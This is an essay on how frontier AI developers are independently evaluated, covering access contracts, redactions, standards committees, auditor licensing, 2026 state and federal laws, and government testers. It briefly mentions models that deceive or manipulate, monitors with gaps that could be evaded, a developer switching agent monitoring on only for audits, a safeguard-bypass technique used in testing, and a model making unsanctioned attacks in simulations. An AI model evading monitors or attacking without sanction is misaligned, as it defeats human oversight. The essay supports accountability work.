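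Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception, manipulation and similar behaviour. Transluce will see at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it is not allowed to publish results about such models. A good public report will therefore provide no evidence about the models that most need outside scrutiny. OpenAI must also approve the staff Transluce sends, and may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest.

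| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team and time | Six staff; Amodei pledged ongoing access | Six staff for four months | Six weeks from early December, with a fuller assessment planned for 2027 |
| Access | Close to an employee's | Selected models, training data, records and researchers | A handful of models, selected tests and many transcripts |
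| What the company may redact | Any non-public information | Confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Another limit | Anthropic can refuse requests for evidence | Staff statements need attestation or independent proof | No published results on internal-only models |
| What readers may learn about the limits | Whether redactions occurred and whether findings depend on them | How redactions and refused attestations affect the conclusions | Which requests OpenAI refused, and whether restrictions affected the conclusions |

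NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot appears much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Altman had promised. Transluce writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz is glad that the pilot is happening and accepts that it may fulfil OpenAI's promise under the White House accord, but he seems right to argue that it falls short of Altman's own pledge.

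Anthropic offers broader access, but OpenAI's agreements are better in some respects. Under its agreement, Transluce can publish a list of what it asked for and didn't get. It can also take a dispute to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive Transluce's complete findings. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research says its right to explain the conditions and limits of its work is essential. A good contract would combine Anthropic's access with these provisions.

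### The case for secrecy

METR was studying what makes Anthropic's research faster, so competitors might have used METR's best evidence to speed up their own. Anthropic wants AI companies to slow down together, but publishing its most effective methods could speed them up. Redacting is also reversible, unlike publishing, because a company can release a withheld fact later. This is a serious safety argument for the redactions, even though they also protect Anthropic's business.

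Other evidence could help attackers. If an evaluator finds that a monitor misses some behaviour, publishing the details before the company fixes the monitor would show people how to evade it. Evaluators are also targets, so giving more people access to a company's secrets makes a leak more likely. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public AI models in March and later tried to reach internal data through a connection it had exposed by mistake. METR believes they got no sensitive information but considered both incidents near-misses.

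Evaluators working on site may also come across secrets unrelated to their task, and could later take what they know to a competitor. Charnock and colleagues suggest supervising evaluators, limiting what they can take off site and imposing a waiting period before they join a rival. The paper also acknowledges that companies worry about legal and reputational damage if an evaluator uncovers impropriety. Fear of embarrassment is a poor reason to suppress a finding, but a company can reasonably ask in advance what will happen to evidence that prosecutors or litigants might demand.

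Attestation has a sensible purpose too. Engineers make offhand remarks, misremember dates and sometimes speak about systems they don't run. If every remark could appear in a report, many would stop talking frankly to evaluators.

### Why critics want the evidence

METR published Anthropic's explanation for the redactions without endorsing it, and told readers that they had to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions but acknowledged that they made METR's work harder to check.

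Cotra argues that this matters more in AI than in established fields because AI has no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful system might try to escape human control, and companies may have trained their models, deliberately or not, to do well on the available tests. Financial auditors can keep a client's records private partly because the profession broadly agrees on how to examine them. AI researchers are still working out what counts as good evidence, and to do that they need to see more than evaluators' verdicts.

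Worry about competitors also doesn't justify hiding evidence from everyone. In November Liam Byrne, chair of the British House of Commons business committee, wrote to Anthropic about METR's report. On 4 December Pip White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused to give the committee the full report or the omitted information. White (2026) accepted that this makes METR's work hard for others to verify, and called it a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess.

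A parliamentary committee does not compete with Anthropic, but its members could leak secrets and may lack the expertise to interpret them. Anthropic already trusts METR's staff with the same information. It could instead let a technical adviser to the committee read the full report in Anthropic's London office and tell the members whether the evidence supports the conclusions.

Secrecy can also make a company seem more certain than it is. Anthropic's public risk report in August described a large speed-up from AI that fell short of doubling the pace of its research. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below a twofold speed-up, but the company considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. The public statement matched the central estimate but left out this doubt, which would have interested readers. To Anthropic's credit, METR could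 reveal the difference, but nobody outside the company would have known about it without an evaluator who had read both versions.

The argument about competitors also weakens with time. A training method that would help a rival today may be common knowledge in a year, so a redaction should have an expiry date.

### Publishing both versions of a review

A company can respond to a draft review by correcting its own report before anyone else sees it. This usually improves the report, but it can erase the evidence that the evaluator found a problem. In early 2026 METR dealt with this by publishing two reviews of the same document.

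Anthropic wrote a report on the risk that its model Claude Opus 4.6 might commit sabotage. METR reviewed the 11 February version and a revised version from 3 March, published both reviews, and listed the differences in an appendix. It recommended the first review to readers because that review covered the report as METR had originally received it.

METR did the same for the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report that considered whether its models could automate research. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, and in its original review METR criticised the survey's sample size, wording and coarse answer options. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing response as a negative one. On the report's evidence alone, METR would probably have rejected the conclusion that the risk was very low. It accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests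 of the model.

If METR had published only its updated review, readers might never have learned about errors that Anthropic had since corrected. Because METR published both versions, readers can also check whether it softened its opinion after talking to the company. METR kept its main criticism, repeating in the updated review that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

METR also read Anthropic's unredacted sabotage report and judged the redactions against four criteria, including their scope (METR, 2026). For an earlier pilot in October 2025, METR received both the redacted and unredacted drafts, so it could compare what it knew with what readers would know.

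Comparing two versions of a report shows what changed after the first review, but not what the company suggested while the evaluator was writing the first version. An evaluator should therefore finish its draft before showing it to the company, and keep a dated copy.

### Clauses an access contract needs

1. The evaluator gets the access that an employee doing a similar risk assessment would have. If the company refuses a request, it must give a written reason, and the evaluator may publish the request and the refusal.
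2. The company provides a complete index of the relevant records, and the evaluator chooses its own samples from it. In the earlier example, the evaluator would have noticed the missing team.
3. The evaluator has a minimum number of working days, and the count stops while it waits for data or equipment.
4. The evaluator alone chooses its methods and writes its conclusions. The company may send corrections in writing, and the evaluator publishes the original and updated versions with a list of substantive changes.
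5. The contract lists every permitted reason for a redaction, and embarrassment is not one of them. "Intellectual property" covers only details that would help a competitor or an attacker.
6. The company cannot redact a conclusion, the evaluator's confidence in it, or a statement that it depends on redacted evidence.
7. The company has, say, 14 days to request redactions, and silence counts as consent. Each redaction expires after a year unless the company gives a new reason to keep it.
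8. If an employee's statement needs attestation, the company has ten working days to answer. The evaluator may describe the subject of any statement that the company refuses to confirm, and the company may not try to identify or punish the employee.
9. The board's safety committee and at least one qualified outsider with no stake in the company receive the full report.
10. The company cannot end the contract because of a finding. If either side ends it early, both must publish the date and their reasons.

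These clauses would burden the company. Evaluators would make more requests, lawyers would have to justify each redaction, and a secret might still be valuable when its year of confidentiality ended. The company might also need more than 14 days to fix an urgent security problem, so the contract should allow one extension for that purpose.

Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators publish detailed reports at least every quarter, and that the company then publish its plan for acting on the recommendations. A regular schedule would also limit the damage from a delay, because readers would notice if a report was late.

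### How to read a redacted report

The conclusions in a redacted report usually deserve different amounts of trust. In METR's November report, for example, the main benchmark analysis found that Anthropic's scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. This published evidence makes some acceleration likely, but does not by itself establish that the rate had doubled.

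METR also guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the acceleration. Outsiders cannot see some of the evidence METR used to weigh other explanations, and Anthropic's staff did not agree on an answer. A careful reader would therefore be most confident that Anthropic is improving its models faster than before, less confident that it is doing so twice as fast, and least confident in the 80 percent figure.

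Readers should next look for the contract's terms on redaction. If the contract allows redaction of any non-public information, a blacked-out passage shows only that the passage wasn't already public. If it allows redaction only for a few stated reasons, readers can ask whether the reason given is plausible. A report may have been redacted or reviewed by the company even if it mentions neither.

It also helps to ask which conclusion the company would want its redactions to favor. This can be hard to tell, as when Anthropic might want to look fast to investors and slow to regulators, so its redactions do not obviously make METR's estimate too high or too low. The company's interest is much clearer in a report that calls a model safe just before its release, and redactions around that conclusion deserve more suspicion.

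Anyone acting on the report should work out what they would do based on the published evidence alone. If a government decides that acceleration of even 1.4 times justifies closer monitoring of Anthropic, it can act on what METR has published. If a stricter measure would make sense only at twice the old rate, it should ask to examine the redacted evidence in confidence before deciding.

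## Setting the standards and licensing the evaluators

Even an evaluator with full access needs a standard to judge the company against, and people who rely on its findings need some assurance that it is competent. Most people who know enough to write the standard work for AI companies or for firms that hope to sell evaluations. In older industries, such interested parties write the rules together under a procedure meant to stop any of them from controlling the result, and other bodies license or accredit the organisations that apply the rules.

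### How interested parties write a fair standard

The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) is a private nonprofit that accredits other organisations to write standards. It approves a document as an American National Standard only if the organisation followed a set procedure:

- Anyone whom the standard directly and materially affects may take part. Voting members don't have to join the organisation, and fees must not keep people out.
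- The organisation sorts voting members into categories such as producers, users and general interest. On a safety standard, no category should normally hold more than a third of the seats. On other subjects, none should hold a majority.
- Approval requires consensus, which means more than a simple majority but less than unanimity. In ANSI's sample rule, most members must return a ballot, and two-thirds of those voting yes or no must approve.
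- The organisation publishes its draft for comment, tries to resolve each objection and tells the objector in writing what it decided and why. Members see any unresolved objections and may change their votes.
- Anyone who thinks the organisation broke these rules can appeal to it and then to ANSI. Appeals concern the procedure, not the technical merits.

Suppose a safety committee has 24 seats, eight of them held by AI developers, and approves standards by two-thirds of the votes cast, not counting abstentions. If everyone votes, approval takes 16 votes, so the developers can neither pass a standard alone nor block one that all the others support. But if only 13 members return ballots and one abstains, eight votes are enough, and the developers could approve the standard over four objections.

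Low turnout is a realistic worry because writing a standard can take years of unpaid meetings, which a large company can staff more easily than a consumer group. Requiring approval from two-thirds of all seats would prevent a few attendees from passing a standard, but absent members could then block everything. It would be better to pay the expenses of members without a commercial sponsor. The committee also needs a strict rule for assigning members to categories. For example, a consultant who earns most of her income from one developer should not count as "general interest".

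### Company influence over Europe's AI standards

The European Union's AI Act states its requirements for high-risk systems in general terms, such as accuracy and human oversight. In May 2023 the European Commission asked two standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to work out the technical details. Once the Commission has formally cited one of their standards, the law presumes that a company following it meets the corresponding requirements. The legal scholars Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius had warned in 2021 that much of the real rule-making would happen in standards committees.

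In January 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, examined the committee responsible and found that 55 percent of its 143 members worked for companies or consultancies and 9 percent came from civil society groups. If companies and consultancies counted as one category, the committee would fail ANSI's balance test for safety standards.

The companies have less formal power than these numbers suggest. National standards bodies cast the deciding votes, and the Commission's request excluded ETSI, a third European organisation, where member companies have their own votes. The committee also needs the knowledge of engineers at AI companies. But whoever drafts a long technical text shapes it well before the vote. Consumer groups and trade unions can comment on European drafts, some with EU funding, but they have no vote at the European level.

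The dispute is hard to settle because the standards mix technical questions with political ones. Engineers can work out how to measure a hiring system's error rate, but they have no special authority to decide how many qualified applicants it may wrongly reject. Legislators should set such limits and leave the measurement to the committee.

Fair procedure is also slow. The standards were not ready by the Commission's original deadline of April 2025. That October, CEN and CENELEC adopted emergency measures, including one that lets a draft be published without a separate final vote if it has passed its public enquiry. This saves months, but it removes one of the last chances to object to changes made after the enquiry.

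### Rival companies as reviewers

MLCommons, an industry consortium whose members include competing chipmakers, runs the MLPerf tests of how fast computers train and run AI models. Companies test their own machines and submit the results, with code and logs, by a common deadline. Before MLCommons publishes anything, the competitors examine one another's entries and file objections, and a committee of participants rules on them. In the "closed" division, everyone runs the same model and must reach the same accuracy, so a company can't gain speed by accepting worse answers.

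This works because each reviewer has the skill to find a rival's mistake and a commercial reason to look for it. It doesn't help if a company doesn't take part. AMD first entered its main AI chips in August 2024, long after Nvidia had made the tests part of its marketing. Reviewers may also go easy on a practice they all use.

In December 2024 MLCommons released AILuminate, which grades how models respond to requests in 12 hazard categories. Competitors have a harder time reviewing each other's results on this benchmark because the official test uses hidden prompts, which they cannot inspect without spoiling it. They may also share an interest in defining hazards narrowly, since a failure outside the definition lowers nobody's grade. Competitors are therefore good at checking whether everyone ran the same test under the same conditions, but people outside the industry should help decide what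 counts as dangerous.

### Impartiality rules for those who apply a standard

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish rules for organisations that inspect, test and certify. In most countries, a national accreditation body checks whether these organisations meet the rules and rechecks them periodically.

| Standard | Who it covers | Main impartiality rules |
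|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 17020 | Inspection bodies | An independent "Type A" body and its staff may not design, make, supply, own, use or maintain the items they inspect. "Type B" bodies inspect only for their own organisation. "Type C" bodies may also make or supply such items if they keep those jobs separate from inspection. |
| ISO/IEC 17025 | Testing and calibration laboratories | The laboratory must keep looking for risks to its impartiality, including staff relationships, and show how it removes or reduces them. |
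| ISO/IEC 17065 | Certifiers of products, processes and services | The certifier may not make or sell what it certifies, or act as a consultant to its clients. Somebody who did not carry out the evaluation must make the final decision. |

An AI company's own testing team could qualify under ISO/IEC 17025, which demands impartiality but not separate ownership. Buyers should therefore ask who owns an accredited AI laboratory. ISO/IEC 17065, the strictest of the three for outside bodies, requires a mechanism, such as a committee, through which a balanced group of interested parties can oversee the certifier's impartiality. If management ignores the group's advice, the group may take independent action, such as telling the accreditation body.

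None of the three stops the client from choosing and paying the organisation that checks it. They manage the resulting conflict of interest through structure and paperwork, which don't ensure that anyone checks the right things.

### The certifier that missed a fraud

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, sold breast implants to hundreds of thousands of women worldwide. European law required a "notified body", a private certifier designated by a national government, to approve the implants' design and PIP's quality system. PIP hired and paid the German certifier TÜV Rheinland to do this. The approved design used medical silicone, but for years PIP filled many of the implants with a cheaper industrial gel.

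TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance, so employees could hide the industrial gel. TÜV Rheinland did not test the implants or examine the business records, which could have shown that PIP was buying too little approved silicone for the number of implants it made. French regulators discovered the fraud in March 2010, and a court later sentenced PIP's founder to four years in prison.

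A German patient sued TÜV Rheinland, and in 2017 the EU's Court of Justice held that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or read business records, but had to take all necessary steps once they saw evidence that a device might not comply. French appeal courts found in 2021 that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent, while the company maintained that PIP had deceived it.

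The payment arrangement probably mattered indirectly, because a certifier that demanded invoices and arrived unannounced would have cost more and annoyed its clients, who could have hired another one. There is no good evidence that TÜV Rheinland ignored the fraud to keep its fee. The EU has since required unannounced audits of medical device makers at least once every five years, and officials now check notified bodies more closely.

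An AI audit could fail in the same way. Suppose a developer's written policy is to monitor all its AI agents, but it turns the monitor on only when auditors are due. An auditor who reads the policy and watches the monitor run on the scheduled day would find full compliance. Electricity bills and computing logs from other weeks might show otherwise, just as PIP's invoices might have.

### Inspecting the auditors

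The PCAOB, the fee-funded US regulator of auditors, inspects audit firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and smaller ones at least every three years. Inspectors choose some audits at random and others because they look risky. They read the auditor's working papers, question the staff and assess whether the evidence was strong enough to support the auditor's opinion.

In 2024, audit inspectors found that auditors had too little evidence to support their opinions in 39 percent of the audits reviewed, down from 46 percent the year before. For the four largest audit firms, the figure was 20 percent. These rates don't describe the average audit because inspectors seek out difficult cases, and weak evidence doesn't mean that a company's accounts were wrong. They do show that licensed professionals often fail to meet detailed standards.

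The PCAOB publishes these failings without naming the client. It keeps its criticisms of a firm's quality controls private for 12 months and then publishes only those the firm has failed to fix. An inspector of AI evaluators could copy the 12-month deadline, which gives firms a strong reason to improve. Hiding the client's identity would be harder, since there are only a handful of frontier developers and readers could often guess which one it was. The inspector would also need to see the developer's confidential records, so access contracts should permit this from the start.

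### What the 2026 state laws require

None of the four main state laws on outside AI assessment sets up routine inspections like the PCAOB's. Their independence rules also differ considerably.

| Law | Who approves the evaluator | Who must use one | Rules on independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | The Government Operations Agency, under criteria due by January 2028 | Nobody | No operational or management dependence on the company; fees at market rates, whatever the result |
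| California AB 1405 | The same agency, through a register required from 2029 | Nobody, but unregistered auditors may not do the audits it covers | No interest likely to impair judgement; no auditing of one's own work; no job talks during an audit |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | The Department of Consumer Protection, for up to five bodies | Nobody | Approved bodies must be independent third parties, but propose their own conflict policies |
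| Illinois SB 315 | Nobody | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million, every year from 2028 | Neither side may have a financial interest in the other; no payment that depends on the result |

**California.** Earlier versions of SB 813 offered AI companies much more legal protection than the final law does. The drafting history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that one version would have given a developer a defence against injury claims if an approved body had certified its model. A later version would have presumed that such a developer had taken reasonable care. Under the final law, an audit is only relevant evidence, so companies have less to gain from finding a lenient evaluator.

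The law also requires that working groups advise on the standards and include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Including rivals is sensible, but SB 813 doesn't set an ANSI-style limit on the industry's share of the seats, and the agency should add one. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) names Fathom, the nonprofit that promotes IVOs, as the bill's source.

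AB 1405 has the most specific conflict rules of the four. It covers audits of the internal controls that a company needs to comply with state law. A person who had material responsibility for the subject of an audit while working for the company must wait 12 months before auditing it. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), an earlier version also barred auditors from taking a job with the company for 12 months after the audit, but legislators dropped this. The law still bans job talks during the audit, but an auditor can begin them days after signing a favourable report. The ban would have covered a case like that of the METR evaluator who was discussing a job with Anthropic, if the law had applied to that assessment.

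Enforcement relies on complaints. The agency must let people report misconduct online, and auditors may not punish employees who do. The agency may investigate a report and remove an auditor from the register, but the law doesn't require it to look for poor work that nobody has reported. Auditors must keep their evidence for ten years, so a future inspector could review it.

Under the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026), each evaluator that applies to the state's pilot proposes which harms it will cover, what level of risk is acceptable and how to measure it, and the department approves or rejects the application. Five approved IVOs could therefore define acceptable risk in five different ways, and a developer could pick the one whose definition is easiest to meet. Kalkar and colleagues describe the pilot as using risk standards set by the state, but the act gives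 evaluators more freedom than that.

The act limits what the developer gains by this. A successful verification is admissible only in private lawsuits over injury or property damage, and only if they concern a risk that the verification covered. A developer cannot use it against the state, and cannot use it at all if the developer misled the IVO or failed to make a required correction. The department may also drop an IVO if a model it verified causes the kind of harm the IVO claimed to prevent and the harm exposes a serious flaw in the IVO's methods. That gives IVOs a reason to be careful, although serious harms may be too rare to expose a lenient IVO before the pilot ends in March 2031.

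Illinois' SB 315 was the first state law to require outside audits of large AI developers, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The auditor checks whether the developer has met the law's requirements. One of these is to follow a safety framework that the developer wrote itself, so a developer with a weak framework could pass.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* entitles auditors to all the material they reasonably need, including unredacted documents, though the developer may make them read it on site and forbid them to take notes. The audit report must list the people who did the audit and any conflicts of interest they have. The developer then publishes a redacted copy within 30 days. The state's attorney general and emergency management agency may also request a copy, which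 the developer can redact.

The act doesn't define "financial interest". Shares clearly count, but it is less clear whether the term covers an auditor that relies on the developer's software, as Accenture relies on Anthropic's, or one whose donors own part of the developer. Illinois should settle this before 2028, because otherwise each developer will choose the reading that suits it.

### The federal bills and who should license

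Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026, and it had not advanced by October, when Kalkar and colleagues surveyed the laws. The bill would create two layers of checking. Developers with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending over three years would need an annual compliance audit. The conflict-of-interest rules for this audit are almost the same as those in Illinois (Office of Rep. Trahan, *The FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

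Developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending would also have to hire a licensed IVO. The IVO would judge whether the developer's safety measures were adequate, which goes further than checking whether the developer had followed its own framework. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model.

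The test of adequacy is worryingly loose. According to Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a developer must reduce risk enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A developer could justify almost any danger by predicting enormous benefits, and it would also choose the IVO that assessed the prediction. The bill does require Congress's audit office to report every year on whether IVOs remain independent of the industry. But it would block new state requirements on frontier audits, and its sponsors name the Illinois law as a target.

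A discussion draft that the sponsors released in June would have had the Center for AI Standards and Innovation license the IVOs. The center also tests models, so this arrangement would break a rule proposed by Kalkar and colleagues, that whoever designates evaluators must not evaluate. A body that did both would compete with the firms it licensed, and it could not realistically revoke its own licence after a poor evaluation. Kalkar and colleagues also argue that an IVO cannot credibly certify its own staff, methods or designation.

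The July bill gives licensing to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. This is only a partial improvement because the center is also part of the Commerce Department, so the same Secretary would oversee both the government's testers and the official who licenses private ones. An independent board with members serving fixed terms would separate the two jobs more convincingly.

### Assurance levels and an auditor of auditors

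A licence shows that an evaluator is qualified, but not how thorough a particular audit was. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show this. At AAL-1, which matches the best current practice, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At AAL-2 the auditor sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and examines risks across the whole organisation. They recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

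AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out any deception by the company large enough to matter. TÜV Rheinland's work at PIP fell far short of that, but a surgeon who saw the certification mark on an implant had no way to tell, and a published level would have helped. Publishing the level could also mislead, because a hurried reader might think AAL-2 is a better safety grade than AAL-1 when it only means a more thorough audit. Reports should therefore print the level and the verdict separately.

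Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to disclose their financial relationships, and contracts to include standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. They would require a waiting period for people moving between developers and auditors, in either direction. California's AB 1405 has no waiting period for auditors who leave for a developer.

To enforce such rules, the paper proposes a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB. The nonprofit would set standards, subject to government approval, and could revoke an auditor's accreditation. Many of the paper's contributors work for organisations that already evaluate AI or might sell audits, including METR, Apollo Research and the testing company UL Solutions. These organisations stand to gain if governments require more audits, but the proposal would also place them under new supervision.

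Some of the rules already exist. Shea Brown, who runs the AI audit firm BABL AI, argues in *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance* (Brown, 2026) that AI policymakers keep reinventing what accountants settled long ago. The international standard ISAE 3000 covers assurance of things other than past financial accounts. It requires an independent practitioner and criteria that are relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. The European Commission drew on this standard for the audits that large online platforms must undergo.

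Those audits worked reasonably well for checking whether a platform had followed a process. They were less successful at assessing how its algorithms behaved, because there were no agreed criteria and each audit firm had to develop its own. Brown's firm sells this kind of work, but the experience supports the point that AI needs better tests more urgently than a new definition of independence. Standard-setters could adopt the accountants' rules as a minimum and add those that AI requires, such as limits on free model access and shared offices.

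### Whether licensing favours large incumbents

Critics of licensing argue that it protects companies already in the market. This could happen among both AI developers and evaluators. For developers, critics worry that an audit would take a larger share of a small company's revenue. A $3 million audit would take 0.6 percent of revenue from a developer earning $500 million, but 0.006 percent from one earning $50 billion. Illinois and the federal bill reduce this burden by exempting smaller developers, though a company just below a threshold would have a reason to stay below it.

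Anthropic and OpenAI backed the Illinois law, which a column in The Korea Times (2026) noted with some surprise. The X Radio reports that amendments clarifying auditors' qualifications addressed concerns from Anthropic, among others. This doesn't prove that the two companies wanted to burden their rivals. NetChoice, a trade association for large technology companies, opposed the bill, so those companies were not united behind it.

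NetChoice's *Testimony in Opposition to Illinois SB 315* (2026) objected that developers could face penalties of up to $3 million even though no recognised standards or certified auditors exist for frontier safety audits. The gap is real, but the 2028 start date leaves time to narrow it, and firms have little reason to train auditors until somebody has to hire them. Illinois could help by publishing interim criteria in 2027 and treating the first year's audits leniently where those criteria prove unclear.

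The danger is greater for evaluators, and credit rating agencies are a cautionary example. The SEC gave official status to three agencies in 1975 and admitted only a few more over the next 25 years. Mergers had brought the number back to three by the end of 2000. The SEC had never set formal criteria, so newcomers could not know how to qualify. Congress replaced this arrangement with a registration system in 2006.

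Some of the new AI rules could have similar effects. Illinois wants auditors to have experience employing or hiring experts in frontier model safety, which a new firm may lack. In California, licensed accountants who follow their own profession's standards automatically satisfy AB 1405's independence rules, and their own board investigates complaints against them. This spares accountants from obeying two sets of rules but gives established accounting firms an advantage over specialist AI evaluators. Security costs can also put small firms at a disadvantage. If protecting developers' secrets costs $1 million a year, a firm that does 20 audits a year pays $50,000 per audit, while a newcomer that does two pays $500,000.

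Leaving the market unlicensed would not help buyers much. In Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, Brown observes that buyers can't tell which audit firms are able to do the work. Fathom reports that buyers rely on reputation and personal networks, which favours well-known firms even without licensing. A licence with published criteria could help a good but unknown firm prove itself.

Several rules would keep the market open to small and new firms. The licensing body should decide applications by a deadline and explain any refusal in writing. It should license small firms for particular kinds of test, such as biological risk, instead of requiring every firm to cover all of them. The FRONTIER Act would let a licensed IVO subcontract specialised work while remaining responsible for it, so newcomers could gain experience as subcontractors. Several small evaluators could also share one secure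 facility.

How many evaluators to license depends on who chooses among them. If developers choose their own evaluators, a longer list makes it easier to find a lenient evaluator. If an independent body assigns the work, a longer list adds capacity and makes it easier to replace an evaluator that performs badly. Governments should therefore introduce independent assignment before licensing many more evaluators.

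## Keeping government evaluators neutral

Governments may not be neutral evaluators, even though they don't sell AI models and can pay for tests out of taxes. They want their own countries' companies to succeed, and they often need a developer's permission to test an unreleased model. The best-known government evaluators, in Britain and the United States, are also part of ministries, so politicians can replace their heads and redirect their work.

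### What a government has at stake

Ministers seek partnerships with the AI companies whose models their officials test. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute (AISI), and on the same day it announced a partnership with Anthropic to explore uses of AI in public services. The American evaluator, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also promotes its national industry. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* describes it as industry's "primary point of contact" in the government and as a key part of NIST's work to advance American leadership in AI. Publicly finding that an American model is dangerous would make it harder for CAISI to promote American industry.

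Security agencies want to learn about dangerous AI abilities early, and may prefer to keep them secret if they could use them themselves. AISI shares work with the National Cyber Security Centre, part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, and Adam Beaumont, AISI's director in late 2025, came from GCHQ. These ties give AISI expertise it could hardly get elsewhere. But when AISI leaves something out of a report, readers can't tell whether this protects the public or an agency's plans.

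AISI's dependence on companies is easier to see. Jones (2026) reports in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 without submitting it to AISI, the first time it had bypassed the institute. A month earlier, AISI had published an embarrassing report about the behaviour of Mythos 5. There is no evidence that Anthropic was retaliating. The company said that only American organisations could use the new model for now, and that it was working with the US government to widen access. The US government had temporarily banned exports of the previous generation that summer. AISI therefore depends on US government decisions as well as on the companies.

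### Two institutes that politicians can remake

| | AISI | CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| Place in government | A directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | Part of NIST, in the Commerce Department |
| Legal basis | Prime Minister Rishi Sunak set it up in November 2023 without a statute | The Biden administration set it up in November 2023 without a statute; the Commerce Secretary re-established it in June 2025 |
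| Budget | About $80 million a year | $10 million a year |
| Head | A civil servant whom the department appoints | An official whom the Commerce Department appoints; NIST's head is filling in |
| Agreements with developers | Voluntary work with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI | Voluntary agreements, starting with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 |
| What it publishes | Test results on American and Chinese models, research and free testing software | Mainly assessments of Chinese models and guidance for evaluators |

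CAISI's recent history shows that it has little protection. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that the government hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days, and that his replacement resigned after a few months. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had since asked CAISI's staff to report to it informally. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a similar account from The Information that three senior officials were to move to the White House. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

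Even CAISI's name has changed since President Trump ordered federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence". It is now officially CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. *We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself* (Dinner, 2026) describes the order's effects at NASA.

Critics fear that the White House could soften an evaluator's findings to please the industry. Others argue that an evaluator close to the president could gain influence and funding. Both could be right, since a warning from inside the White House may get a faster response, but foreign governments and rival companies have less reason to believe it.

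ABC News also reports that CAISI has stopped publishing its research, and that Congress began asking in August why its safety reports on certain systems had stopped. The claim that CAISI has stopped publishing is somewhat overstated. In late November, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) asked for comments on draft guidance, and NIST lists an assessment of GLM-5.3, a model the Chinese company Z.ai released in August.

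The list is imbalanced in a different way, though, because every model it names as the subject of an assessment since 2025 is Chinese. CAISI also tests American models, but it mostly shares those results privately with the developers. AISI has been more even-handed in public. Although it relies on OpenAI's goodwill for access, it reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models.

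### CAISI's evaluations of Chinese models

In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration told CAISI to evaluate frontier models from China and publish the results. By singling out Chinese models, this instruction breaks Buterin's first rule, that a neutral mechanism should not name the people it affects. CAISI could still test the chosen models fairly.

In September 2025, CAISI compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark, and one American model did similar work for 35 percent less. When testers used a common technique for getting around safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many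 misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the results as a comparison of "American vs. adversary AI" and said that "American AI dominates." Lutnick oversaw CAISI and had re-established it three months earlier. His remarks don't change any score, but they gave a Chinese company good reason to doubt that the people in charge wanted a fair comparison.

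That doubt applies most to the test of political narratives. CAISI reported no matching count of misleading narratives from the American government, so readers cannot tell from its finding which country's models are more propagandistic overall. The security tests are more convincing because a model that helps criminals is dangerous no matter who made it.

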